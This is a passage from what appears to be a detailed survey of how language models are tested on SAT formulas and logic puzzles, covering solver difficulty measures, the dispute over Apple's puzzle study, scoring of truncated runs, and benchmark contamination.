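At the smaller budget, Nemotron used more tokens on the formulas that are easy for solvers. At the larger budget it used more on the hard ones, but with only 24 runs of each kind, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On expanders at the smaller budget, token use rose with the conflict count (a correlation of 0.33). Formula length accounted for all of this correlation, which fell to −0.01 once Verma controlled for the number of clauses.

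The unsatisfiable random formulas led to the longest runs. Glucose solves them in only about ten conflicts at these sizes, yet all 28 runs that gave a verdict at the smaller budget reached the limit, and only one of the 28 verdicts was right. Leaving out cut-off runs could distort the comparison between expanders and ladders, because the missing runs are the longest.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern on logic-grid puzzles. OpenAI's o1 models used more reasoning tokens on puzzles where Z3 had more conflicts. But puzzle size grew along with the conflict count, so this result doesn't contradict Verma's. A model that writes a little for every clue, cell or clause will write more on larger problems, whether or not it is searching.

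### Equal numbers of clauses

*Beyond Clause Count*, by Jiang and Cai (2026), had already compared Tseitin formulas on different graphs. They kept the number of clauses equal and used implication chains and random 3-SAT formulas as controls. Some Tseitin families were still much harder for language models than others, and Jiang and Cai proposed that refutation difficulty is a better guide than formula size to how hard a formula is for a model.

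That need not conflict with Verma's conclusion, because the designs differ. Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses can differ in length, because a vertex with d edges gives 2^(d−1) clauses of d literals each. The table shows examples with 64 clauses.

| Edges per vertex | Vertices | Variables | Literals in the formula | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 192 | 2.67 |
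| 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 4 |

Verma notes that the number of variables, prompt length and clause length varied between Jiang and Cai's families. Any of these could make one family harder than another. Jiang and Cai's evidence also concerns whole families, and they left relating the result on each formula to a solver's effort for future work. Verma measured solver effort formula by formula, kept density nearly constant and used the same maximum clause length for both kinds of graph.

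The findings are compatible, since Llama 4 also shows a large gap, 32 points, between two Tseitin families of similar size. Both studies suggest that a formula's structure affects how well language models perform, and Verma's also suggests that structures that are harder for solvers need not be harder for language models.

The difficulty rankings for solvers and language models agree better in a benchmark that requires proofs. In one task of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, models write a proof in which each step may follow from at most five earlier statements. The strongest models were nearly perfect on the simplest family of problems, where each established fact leads directly to the next. Their accuracy dropped sharply on a group of harder families that includes pigeonhole and Tseitin problems. These families also differ in size and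 notation, so the agreement may have other causes. The models also did not necessarily work as a solver does. For one of the simple problems, the theorem prover Vampire produced a refutation with 16 derived statements, while GPT-5 and three other models found the same direct proof with eight.

### Formulas that no solver finds hard

Es-sebbani and colleagues took another approach to testing the link, using only 2-SAT formulas, which are easy for solvers. In their conference presentation, they argue that a failure on 2-SAT reveals a gap in reasoning, since the search is not hard. They tested ten models with 14 to 120 billion parameters and published detailed scores for seven, all reasoning models except Llama 3.3 70B.

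They built their formulas from four designs:

- In a contradiction cycle, a chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation and another chain leads back, so the formula is unsatisfiable.
- In an equivalence formula, some variables are free and every other variable must equal one of them or its opposite.
- In a backbone formula, pairs of clauses such as "x or a" and "x or ¬a" force certain values, and the remaining clauses are easy to satisfy together.
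- In a bridge formula, one group of clauses has only positive literals, another has only negative ones, and a single clause connects the two groups.

For each design and size, the researchers generated ten formulas and expressed each in six fixed phrasings, giving 60 prompts. They scored the model's verdict and, for satisfiable formulas, whether its assignment satisfied every clause. The table shows the results in percent for two of the strongest models on formulas with 50 clauses.

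| Design | Qwen3-Next 80B: verdict | Qwen3-Next 80B: assignment | GPT-OSS-120B: verdict | GPT-OSS-120B: assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction cycle | 81.7 | none exists | 56.7 | none exists |
| Equivalence | 98.3 | 8.3 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Backbone | 100 | 76.7 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Bridge | 100 | 61.7 | 100 | 83.3 |

Verdicts on the satisfiable formulas were nearly perfect, which is easy to achieve for a model that leans towards answering "satisfiable". The success rate for assignments varied much more between types of formula. GPT-OSS-120B found satisfying assignments for almost all the backbone formulas but hardly any of the equivalence formulas, although both types have 50 clauses of two literals.

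Conflict counts would predict the opposite. In an equivalence formula, choosing a value for any variable forces the values of all the variables linked to it. These forced values never contradict one another, so a backtracking solver can go through the variables in any order without meeting a conflict. In a backbone formula, a solver that first tries x = false meets a contradiction and has to undo the choice. Token limits do not explain GPT-OSS-120B's failures either, because none of its answers were cut off.

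Es-sebbani and colleagues read the models' working and found that the models tried to group equivalent variables early and, when this failed, checked the same relations repeatedly. Equivalence formulas were harder for models when a larger share of the variables were free (p < 0.005 at 20 clauses), although the number of solver conflicts is zero in every case.

As contradiction cycles grew from 5 to 100 clauses, accuracy fell from 100% to 76.7% for Qwen3-Next and from 91.7% to 40% for GPT-OSS-120B. The length of the required refutation grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. We would expect this drop from a model that follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake, though it is also consistent with a model guessing more often as the formulas get longer.

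### Reordering, filler and copies

If a model follows the logic of a formula, changes that preserve that logic should make little difference. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested several such changes, mostly on four models: the two in the table and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4.

Shuffling the clauses had a statistically significant effect on all four designs (p < 0.003 for three of them and p = 0.035 for contradiction cycles). It made backbone formulas harder but equivalence formulas easier. The researchers suggest that placing related clauses side by side can lead a model to settle on a wrong structure too early. The position of the single connecting clause in bridge formulas had no significant effect, perhaps because many models restated the problem as an unordered set of conditions before solving it.

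Filler clauses use only new variables and are always satisfiable, so they don't affect the rest of the formula. Adding 25 fillers to 75 original clauses (or 30 to 20 for equivalence formulas) significantly reduced accuracy on the three satisfiable designs but not on contradiction cycles. Equivalence formulas with 20 original clauses and 30 fillers could still be easier than those with 50 original clauses. Length alone therefore doesn't determine difficulty, even when irrelevant clauses reduce a model's accuracy.

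The researchers also took backbone formulas with 50 clauses and added to each one a copy of itself with new variable names. A model that recognized the repetition could have solved one half and renamed the variables to get the answer for the other. The doubled formulas were about as hard as formulas with 100 different clauses (no significant difference, p > 0.1), and the repetition rarely came up in the models' working.

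The published scores also let us check whether a formula with 100 clauses is as hard as two independent formulas with 50. On average, the four models gave valid assignments for 85% of backbone formulas with 50 clauses. They would solve two such formulas independently about 73% of the time, but on average they solved only 50% of formulas with 100 clauses. The two Phi-4 models, which ran out of tokens most often, account for all of the net shortfall. Qwen3-Next did better than predicted and GPT-OSS-120B did worse.

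Changing the names and setting, for example from party guests to locked doors or lit rooms, had little effect on accuracy as long as the sentences kept a fixed form. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when another language model rewrote each clause as a short piece of narrative, although the rewriting was meant to preserve the logic. Llama 3.3's accuracy also collapsed on scrambled pigeonhole formulas, but in that case the scrambling removed a well-known pattern.

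### What a test designer can infer from a conflict count

A low conflict count on an unsatisfiable formula means that a fairly short refutation exists, because the solver found one. Each learned clause takes at most about one resolution step per variable. Verma's unsatisfiable random formulas with 24 variables had a median of 11 conflicts, so a typical one has a refutation of no more than a few hundred steps. If a model fails on such a formula, the reason is not that every refutation is too long to write down. On a satisfiable formula, a low count shows that the solver found a solution with little backtracking, possibly by luck.

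A high count is less informative than a low one, because another solver or method might be much faster. Adding parities settles a Tseitin formula, and counting pigeons and holes settles a pigeonhole formula, even when the solver's count is high. A high count is most informative on random 3-SAT, where no such shortcut is known, but even there it measures only the work done by one way of searching.

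The designer has to measure whether the conflict count predicts accuracy for each model and format. The cleanest comparison would use random 3-SAT formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses, separate the satisfiable ones from the unsatisfiable ones, and rank the formulas within each group by their median conflict count over several scrambled versions. None of the studies described here did this. If accuracy fell steadily as the conflict count rose, the designer could use the count to set the difficulty for that model. If accuracy didn't change, filtering by conflict count would make the test harder only for solvers.

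## When does the test fail instead of the model?

A model can score badly because a problem has no solution, or because the correct answer is too long for the token budget. The score then reflects a fault in the test. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that gave reasoning models four puzzles. It made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, people or blocks, not by tuning them to a satisfiability threshold, so its results cannot show whether models do worst near one. But anyone who generates test problems with a program can repeat the mistakes that critics found in the study.

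### Apple's puzzle study

The four puzzles were these:

- In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and must bring the whole stack to another peg.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty square and must change places. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other color.
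- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges N blocks from two stacks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek R1 and V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator carried out the proposed moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Each size had only one puzzle, so the 25 attempts show how much a model's answers vary but not how much puzzles of that size differ. It also means a faulty puzzle spoils all 25 attempts.

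On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Unexpectedly, the reasoning models' working grew longer with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse and then got shorter, although the models were far from their token limit. OpenAI's o3-mini showed this most clearly. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit and do not develop problem-solving skills that generalize.

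### River crossings with no solution

In the first version of the study, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs and three people when there were more. A three-person boat cannot bring more than five pairs across, so no model could succeed with six or more pairs, but the study scored these cases as failures.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a short comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point, about the boat, was correct. Lawsen also wrote that models lost marks for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were impossible, but gave no example of a model doing so. The comment became famous as a rebuttal, though The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke and said it was full of errors.

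The first version's text was ambiguous about the boat's capacity. A reader pointed out, in the discussion under *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025), a critique of the study, that the appendix specified a three-person boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs. That could mean that the researchers knew about the limit and used a larger boat for more pairs. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading of the appendix, but the main text gave a capacity of three for all larger puzzles.

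Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They replied that the impossible cases did not affect their conclusion, because models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The models made their first mistake as early as the fourth move.

In an even smaller example they published, with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal positions because it overlooked an agent who was present. It then submitted a sequence of moves that leaves the first actor with the second agent while the first agent is on the other bank. The puzzle can be solved in five moves, so the mistake was the model's.

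*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each setting.

| Boat holds | Solvable for | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | up to 3 pairs | solved with little effort |
| 3 people | up to 5 pairs | worst at 4 and 5 pairs, with the most tokens used |
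| 4 people | any number of pairs | solved reliably, even with 100 pairs |

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive because a boat for four makes search unnecessary. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the routine can't break the safety rule. It takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100. The routine doesn't work with a boat for three, which can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to separate some actors from their agents and plan how to reunite them.

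The results show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty here. They also weaken Apple's reply. Failure with three pairs was a real failure of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the same year, handled that case easily, so the failure was not a limit of reasoning models in general.

The hardest settings were next to the limit of solvability, much as in random 3-SAT. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, but they mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having more solutions and being easier. By their own rule, these puzzles have no solutions. The comparison is also loose, because each setting is a single puzzle, not a family of random puzzles whose solvable share falls as a parameter rises. The puzzles with four and five pairs may be hardest simply because they need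 the longest plans that don't follow a routine.

A tester using random 3-SAT could repeat Apple's mistake on a larger scale. Half the formulas at the crossover are unsatisfiable, so a prompt that demands an assignment without mentioning that there may be none would limit every model's score to about 50%. At higher densities the limit would approach zero, and the resulting curve would look like a collapse in reasoning. Hazra and colleagues avoided this by letting the model report that no solution exists.

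### Answers that do not fit

To move N disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen counted about ten tokens per move. The table applies that figure to Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. The last two columns give the probability that the whole list is correct if each token independently has a 99.9% or 99.99% chance of being correct.

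| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the limit | No mistakes at 99.9% | No mistakes at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 0.004% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | does not fit | does not fit |

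With 13 disks or more, the correct answer is longer than the limit. The first version of the study included these sizes, which no model could have solved in the required format. The revised version stops at 12. Even 12 disks leave little room, because the prompt required models to include the complete list of moves when exploring solutions in their working. A model that wrote the list once there and once in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens.

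But the token limit cannot explain the collapse, which came at eight or nine disks for most models. Lawsen had first assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make the token count grow with the square of the number of moves. Models would then reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. Lawsen withdrew the calculation after readers objected that models don't rewrite the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) still gives the quadratic count when explaining its choice of puzzle.

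Shojaee and colleagues answer more directly that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 50 of 255. By that point, a model has written about 500 tokens of its list of moves, less than 1% of its token limit.

### Small errors in a long list

The last two columns of the table are calculated as in the earlier example of a search with uncorrected errors. If p is the accuracy per token, a list of T tokens is entirely right with probability p^T. Each extra disk doubles T, which roughly squares the probability of success. A model with a constant error rate drops from a good score to almost zero within a few disks, which looks like a sudden loss of ability. At 99.9% accuracy per token, the drop comes between five and nine disks.

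R1's scores fit this account fairly well. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. To solve 18.2% of puzzles that take 255 moves, a model has to get each move right about 99.3% of the time. At that rate it would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time, and there would be a 43% chance of 25 attempts all failing. The typical first error in a failed attempt would come near move 80 with eight disks and near move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues report about move 50 with eight disks and about move 100 with ten for the models they tested.

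"The Illusion of Thinking" treats it as a sign of deeper inconsistency that models sometimes failed before move 50 of the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. But at R1's estimated error rate per move, more than a quarter of all attempts would fail within the first 50 moves, regardless of the number of disks. To rule out a constant error rate, the first error would typically have to come clearly earlier in larger puzzles.

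Lawsen rejects the p^T argument as a proof that models must fail, because it assumes that a model cannot notice a problem and adapt. A model can also correct its draft before answering. The argument still helps interpret scores. If a model's score drops to zero between eight and nine disks, that does not by itself show that the model lost track of the method, because a model that makes one mistake in 150 moves would show the same drop.

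Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, where a model always writes its most probable next token, to check whether random sampling caused the failures. R1 then failed at eight disks instead of nine. This is weak evidence against sampling as the cause, since repeated attempts at temperature zero are almost identical and so count as a single attempt at each size. The result also does not affect the error argument, because a model can make mistakes without random sampling.

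### Splitting the task into steps

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had just reached. They tried three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight. It also used fewer tokens per request at these sizes, although each request required only a short list of moves. The length of the required answer therefore cannot be the whole reason models write less when a puzzle becomes too hard.

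The experiment removes the length limit, but errors still accumulate. Eight disks still require 255 correct moves across all the prompts, and a model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish only 8% of the time. The stepwise prompts may also make the task harder in one respect, since the model has to work out the next move from the middle of a solution instead of continuing a pattern it has already started.

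In a third experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks and usually failed in another way, moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. Marking both failures "wrong" would hide the difference between an illegal move and a legal move that makes no progress. *LEAD* (2026) makes a similar distinction by giving the model the solution method and requiring both the next move and the resulting position, so a grader can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded the right one incorrectly.

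Models also differ greatly in how many steps they can carry out. On a different and simpler task, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out 120 steps in a single response, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If these numbers carried over to Tower of Hanoi, which the study did not test, Gemini would almost finish the seven-disk puzzle and GPT-5 would finish the 11-disk one. The point of collapse would then measure each model's reliability over long sequences.

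### Stopping early and writing a program

Some models stop before writing the full list because of its length. Lawsen quotes one that explained the pattern and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A grader that expects a complete list scores this as zero. According to The Decoder, Chan regards the drop in working length as good judgment because the model avoids thousands of error-prone steps by hand. That may be true of some attempts, but it doesn't explain those in which the model submitted a list with an illegal move near the start. Nobody in this dispute published a count of each kind.

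Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable result, and gives neither the number of trials nor the scores.

Even with many trials, the result would answer a different question. The recursive program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues had given models the same algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. Knowing the method was evidently not what the models lacked. (For Checker Jumping, the algorithm in the revised prompt was only an outline of a backtracking search, so there the model still had to find the moves.)

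A tester has to decide which ability to measure. A model that can write and run code will solve Tower of Hanoi at any practical size, and it can solve small 3-SAT formulas by calling a solver. Testers should allow code if they want to know what an AI system can do, but not if they want to know whether a model can search step by step, because a model asked for a program can recall a well-known algorithm instead of searching.

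### Instructions that differ from the grading

In Blocks World, models were told to find the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen points out that finding a nearly shortest solution takes time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the instruction might spend its tokens looking for improvements that earned no credit. The Checker Jumping prompt has the same wording, but it does no harm there because every solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Each red checker must pass each blue one by a jump, which makes N² jumps, and the remaining distance always takes 2N slides.

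Prompts can also contain mistakes. In one published trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves a two-disk puzzle correctly in three moves and then, according to the annotations, repeats the solution six times. But the model writes twice that the goal description seems to be missing a disk, and the goal it quotes is incomplete. If the prompt really had this fault, some of the repetition was a sensible reaction.

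### Why 3-SAT is different

A satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables lists 100 values, which takes about 300 tokens at three tokens per value, whether the formula is easy or hard. The working gets longer as formulas get harder, and ranged from about 2,000 to 207,000 tokens in the earlier example with 100 variables.

In Tower of Hanoi, the answer doubles in length with every disk, but a simple rule determines each move, so a model that reaches the token limit may have been writing out the correct answer. On a 3-SAT formula, a model that reaches the limit has usually spent its tokens on search, and the failure is evidence of how efficiently it searches. But it may also have spent them copying out clauses, so the tester has to check the working before calling it a reasoning failure.

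Requiring a refutation would bring the Tower of Hanoi problem back, because the answer itself could then outgrow the budget.

### How to score runs that are cut off

Even with a well-designed problem, some runs reach the token limit before they give an answer. One common cause, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, is that the tester copied the limit from an older setup in which models answered immediately. A reasoning model then uses up the limit before it reaches its answer. The measured accuracy therefore depends on the token limit as much as on the model.

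Suppose a model attempts 100 formulas at each of three densities, with these invented results:

| | Density 3 | Density 4.3 | Density 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93 | 48 | 81 |
| Wrong | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Cut off | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy if cut-off runs count as wrong | 93% | 48% | 81% |
| Accuracy if they are left out | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy if all of them had been right | 95% | 88% | 91% |

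Between density 3 and density 4.3, accuracy falls by 45 points if the tester counts cut-off runs as wrong, but by only 15 if the tester leaves them out. Two testers could therefore look at the same runs and one report a collapse near the threshold while the other reports a modest dip.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of formulas that the model solves within the budget. The second is its accuracy on the formulas it finishes, which are probably the easier ones. Leaving out the unfinished formulas therefore overstates the model's ability, most of all near the threshold, where searches are longest. It can also reverse a ranking. A model that finishes 60 of 100 formulas and gets 54 right scores 90% by the second measure, and so ranks above a model that finishes all 100 and gets 75 right.

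The first and last rows of percentages bound the score the model would have received if every run had finished. These bounds are two points apart at density 3, so the tester can ignore the unfinished runs. At density 4.3 they are 40 points apart, so the tester can't tell from this experiment how accurate the model would be without a token limit.

The effect of cut-off responses ranges from negligible to large enough to mislead, depending on how the score is calculated. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models deal with users' preferences, 185 of 8,640 responses were cut off. The score was 83.5% with these counted as wrong, 85.3% without them and 85.6% with all of them counted as right. The study also grouped the tasks in sixes and gave credit only when all six answers were right. That score was 34.9% with cut-off responses counted as wrong and 36.5% with all of them counted as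 right. Leaving out every group with a cut-off response raised it to 38.7%, higher than the model could have scored if it had finished, because most of those groups already contained a mistake. Matched pairs of formulas carry the same risk, because one unfinished run removes the whole pair.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) counted GPT-5's cut-off responses as wrong. Between 3% and 25% of its responses reached the output limit, and excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some intermediate problem sizes. A 58-point rise is possible only if at least 58% of the responses at that problem size were cut off. An overall rate of 25% or less can therefore hide a problem size at which the score depends mainly on the output limit.

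The share of answers that are cut off can also differ between the conditions an experiment compares. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 49.6% of answers were cut off. The rate was 50 to 53% when the prompt contained extra context and 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, the reported accuracy was 63.6%, but 82.9% of the complete answers were right. The researchers discarded the pilot instead of trying to correct it. They also found that one model had run out of tokens in 63.3% of its responses, although their software had read answers from them without an error. A program that extracts the last assignment in a model's working could make the same mistake by taking a candidate that the model was about to reject.

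The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' score for GPT-5 at 50 variables and to Verma's token counts, because both exclude unfinished runs.

A related problem is that scoring abstentions as wrong rewards guessing. If the test requires only a verdict and half the formulas are satisfiable, a model that guesses when it runs short of tokens will get half of those guesses right. In the invented example, guessing on the 40 unfinished formulas at density 4.3 would raise the score from 48% to about 68%. Requiring a witness removes most of this advantage on satisfiable formulas, and reporting abstentions separately shows how common they are.

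*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, handles unfinished runs in a way that others could copy. Its main results count 17 responses that reached a 32,768-token limit as wrong. A separate column gives accuracy on the completed responses, with a warning that the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

Researchers should also publish the number of attempts behind each score. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1's accuracy was 18.2% on one puzzle and 44.1% on another. Neither score is possible with exactly 25 scored attempts, because each would then be a multiple of 4%. The first could come from four successes in 22 attempts, and the second needs at least 34 attempts.

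### Checks before trusting a low score

Most of these faults are cheap to find. River Crossing with six pairs has only 8,192 possible positions, counting the bank of each person and of the boat, and a program can search them all in well under a second. A designer should run these checks before reporting that a model failed:

- Solve every instance with a program and store a solution. If some instances have none, tell the model that "no solution" is a possible answer and give credit for it.
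- Work out the length of the shortest correct answer in the model's own tokens. Allow for a second copy in the working, and leave out sizes that come close to the budget.
- Put known correct answers through the grader, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* did for all 8,640 of its tasks, and then some answers with deliberate errors.
- Read finished prompts at the smallest and largest sizes, and make sure that the grader rewards what the prompt requests.
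- Sort the runs at every density and size into right, wrong, abstained and cut off, and publish the four counts. Put abbreviated answers with the abstentions.
- Repeat the cut-off runs with a larger budget. In the last round of such repeats for *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, 515 of 577 responses finished. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, report it as a curve.
- Record where the first error occurs and what kind it is. In 3-SAT, a misread clause, a value left over from an undone choice and a skipped branch are different failures, and only the last is a failure to search the whole tree.
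- Use many different instances at each setting, so that one faulty or unusually easy problem cannot determine the result.

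## Can these tests be memorized, and do they stay hard as models improve?

A language model has almost certainly never seen a freshly drawn 3-SAT formula with ten variables, but what it learned from older formulas may still raise its score on new ones. It could have memorized particular instances and their answers, learned patterns in a generator's output (such as how often its formulas are satisfiable), or learned a general method of search. Most testers want to measure only the general search method. The table shows where each kind of learning should raise a score.

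| What the model learned | The same formulas again | New formulas, same generator | Formulas from another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular instances | Higher | No change | No change |
| The generator's habits | Higher | Higher | No change |
| A general method | Higher | Higher | Higher |

### How many formulas there are

With ten variables and 43 different clauses, about 10^75 formulas are possible. Many of these formulas are disguised copies of one another, because renaming the variables or swapping a variable with its negation leaves the logic unchanged. There are 10! × 2^10 such changes, about 3.7 billion, so more than 10^65 formulas remain that differ in substance. Very small formulas offer much less protection:

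| Variables | Possible clauses | Clauses chosen | Different formulas | Different after renaming and sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | any number | 256 | 22 |
| 4 | 32 | 17 | 570 million | at least 1.5 million |
| 5 | 80 | 22 | 3 × 10^19 | at least 7 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 960 | 43 | 10^75 | at least 10^65 |

A model's training data could easily have included all 22 kinds of three-variable formula, and Hazra and colleagues included formulas of that size in their pool. Memorization of whole instances is not a realistic concern for formulas with five or more variables.

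A formula that nobody has seen can still be easy to guess. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, and a random assignment satisfies 43 clauses about 0.3% of the time. A program can try all 1,024 without having memorized the formula or using a clever search method. To protect a test against guessing, the tester has to add variables, since each one doubles the number of assignments.

### The collision argument

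Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) formalize this kind of counting argument in *BeyondBench*. Their benchmark has 44 tasks, from sorting lists to Sudoku and SAT, and a program generates the problems for each from parameters and a random seed. They state that every task has more than 10^15 possible problems and assume that a training corpus contains fewer than 10^12 items. If all problems are equally likely, the chance that a new one matches something in the corpus is below 10^12/10^15, or one in a thousand.

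They also give a more general formula. Suppose a developer draws N training items independently, and each has probability q of belonging to the test set. The probability that at least one test item ends up in the training data is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN).

With M equally likely problems and n test items, q equals n/M. For n = 1, M = 10^15 and N = 10^12, the formula gives the same probability of one in a thousand. But Srivastava and colleagues used 1,000 problems for each variation of a task, and for n = 1,000 the probability of at least one match is 63%. The expected number of matches is only one, however, and one remembered answer in 1,000 barely changes a score. For 3-SAT with ten variables and 43 clauses, the expected number of matches is below 10^−49.

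The assumptions are more open to question than the arithmetic. Real training data contains duplicates and favors popular sources, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge, so q can be much larger than n/M. Their problem counts also vary. For the SAT task, with three to eight variables and 5 to 20 clauses, they give only "more than 10^12" problems in one place, and a corpus of 10^12 items could in principle cover that many. For Tower of Hanoi, part of the count comes from labeling the three pegs with different letters, which gives 15,600 versions of each puzzle that are the same in substance.

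The fixed seed is a more practical weakness. The main experiments all used seed 42 so that every model saw the same problems, and the code is public, so anyone can regenerate the test exactly and train a model on it. The collision formula doesn't cover that case because it assumes the training items are independent of the test. Seed length matters too, because a program with a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion formulas at each setting, even if 10^75 exist. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing a long random seed for each evaluation and publishing it only afterwards.

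Even when they have a generator, researchers often publish a fixed set of problems, because comparing models fairly requires identical problems. Zhao and colleagues released the 140 pairs of formulas in SATQuest, and Pati and colleagues released both sets of MathConstraint problems. Like any public test, a published set becomes less reliable over time, since newer models may have been trained on it. But a tester with the generator can draw a second set with the same settings and compare a model's scores on the two. If the model does clearly better on the published set, it was probably trained on those problems.

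### Habits of a generator

Generating new problems doesn't stop a model from exploiting patterns it has learned in how the generator builds them. For example, a model can infer a planted solution from the signs of the literals, or use a formula's density to judge whether it is likely to be satisfiable.

MathConstraint contains a less obvious example. Its main set has 39 types of problem, and for most types, either nearly all instances are satisfiable or nearly all are unsatisfiable. All 21 problems about "graceful" numberings of graphs are satisfiable, and 21 of the 22 about independent sets are unsatisfiable. According to the published counts, always guessing the more common answer for each type would get 273 of the 329 verdicts right, or 83.0%. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, got 79.0% in May 2026.

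The benchmark's main score is harder to game than the verdict column because it also requires a valid solution for each satisfiable problem. The same guesser would score only 25.8% on it, all from the unsatisfiable problems.

### Training a model on the test's own generator

SATQuest supplies formulas both for testing models and for training them. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that could barely solve such problems, and trained it by reinforcement on 3,000 pairs of formulas with three to eight variables. The model earned one point for a correct answer and small bonuses for following the format. They trained three copies, each on one task:

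- find a satisfying assignment for a formula in mathematical notation;
- find one when the formula appears as a story about friends and their favorite cookies;
- find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, in mathematical notation.

The two copies trained on mathematical notation also improved on formulas with more than eight variables, which were not included in their training. Learning to satisfy as many clauses as possible helped with finding a complete solution, but not the other way round. The copy trained on the story version learned less, probably because the model started out so weak at that version that it received few rewards.

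A model trained to find assignments in mathematical notation improved very little on the stories and only slightly more on DIMACS, the plain list of numbers that solvers read. On DIMACS it wrote long, faulty arguments. A general method for satisfying clauses should work in any notation once the model has read the formula correctly, so the model had either learned a procedure tied to one notation or not learned to read the others.

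The trained model's success on larger formulas rules out recall of instances. But the model may still rely on patterns specific to the generator, because the same program produced the larger formulas, with the same mix of short and long clauses. Testing the model on standard random 3-SAT would help show whether it does. By contrast, the small transformers that Pan and colleagues trained handled a different distribution but failed on larger formulas.

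Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five models. They generated 66,000 training problems and tested the models on problems generated with a different seed. The table shows accuracy before and after training on worked answers.

| Model | Easy suite | Medium suite | Hard suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% → 89.2% | 30.3% → 68.4% | 16.4% → 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5% → 94.2% | 63.4% → 81.4% | 52.1% → 66.8% |

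Reinforcement learning gave slightly smaller overall gains. Most of the improvement came from the first 60% of the training data. Making hard problems more than half of the training set raised Qwen2.5-7B's gain on the hard suite only from 12.2 to 14.8 points.

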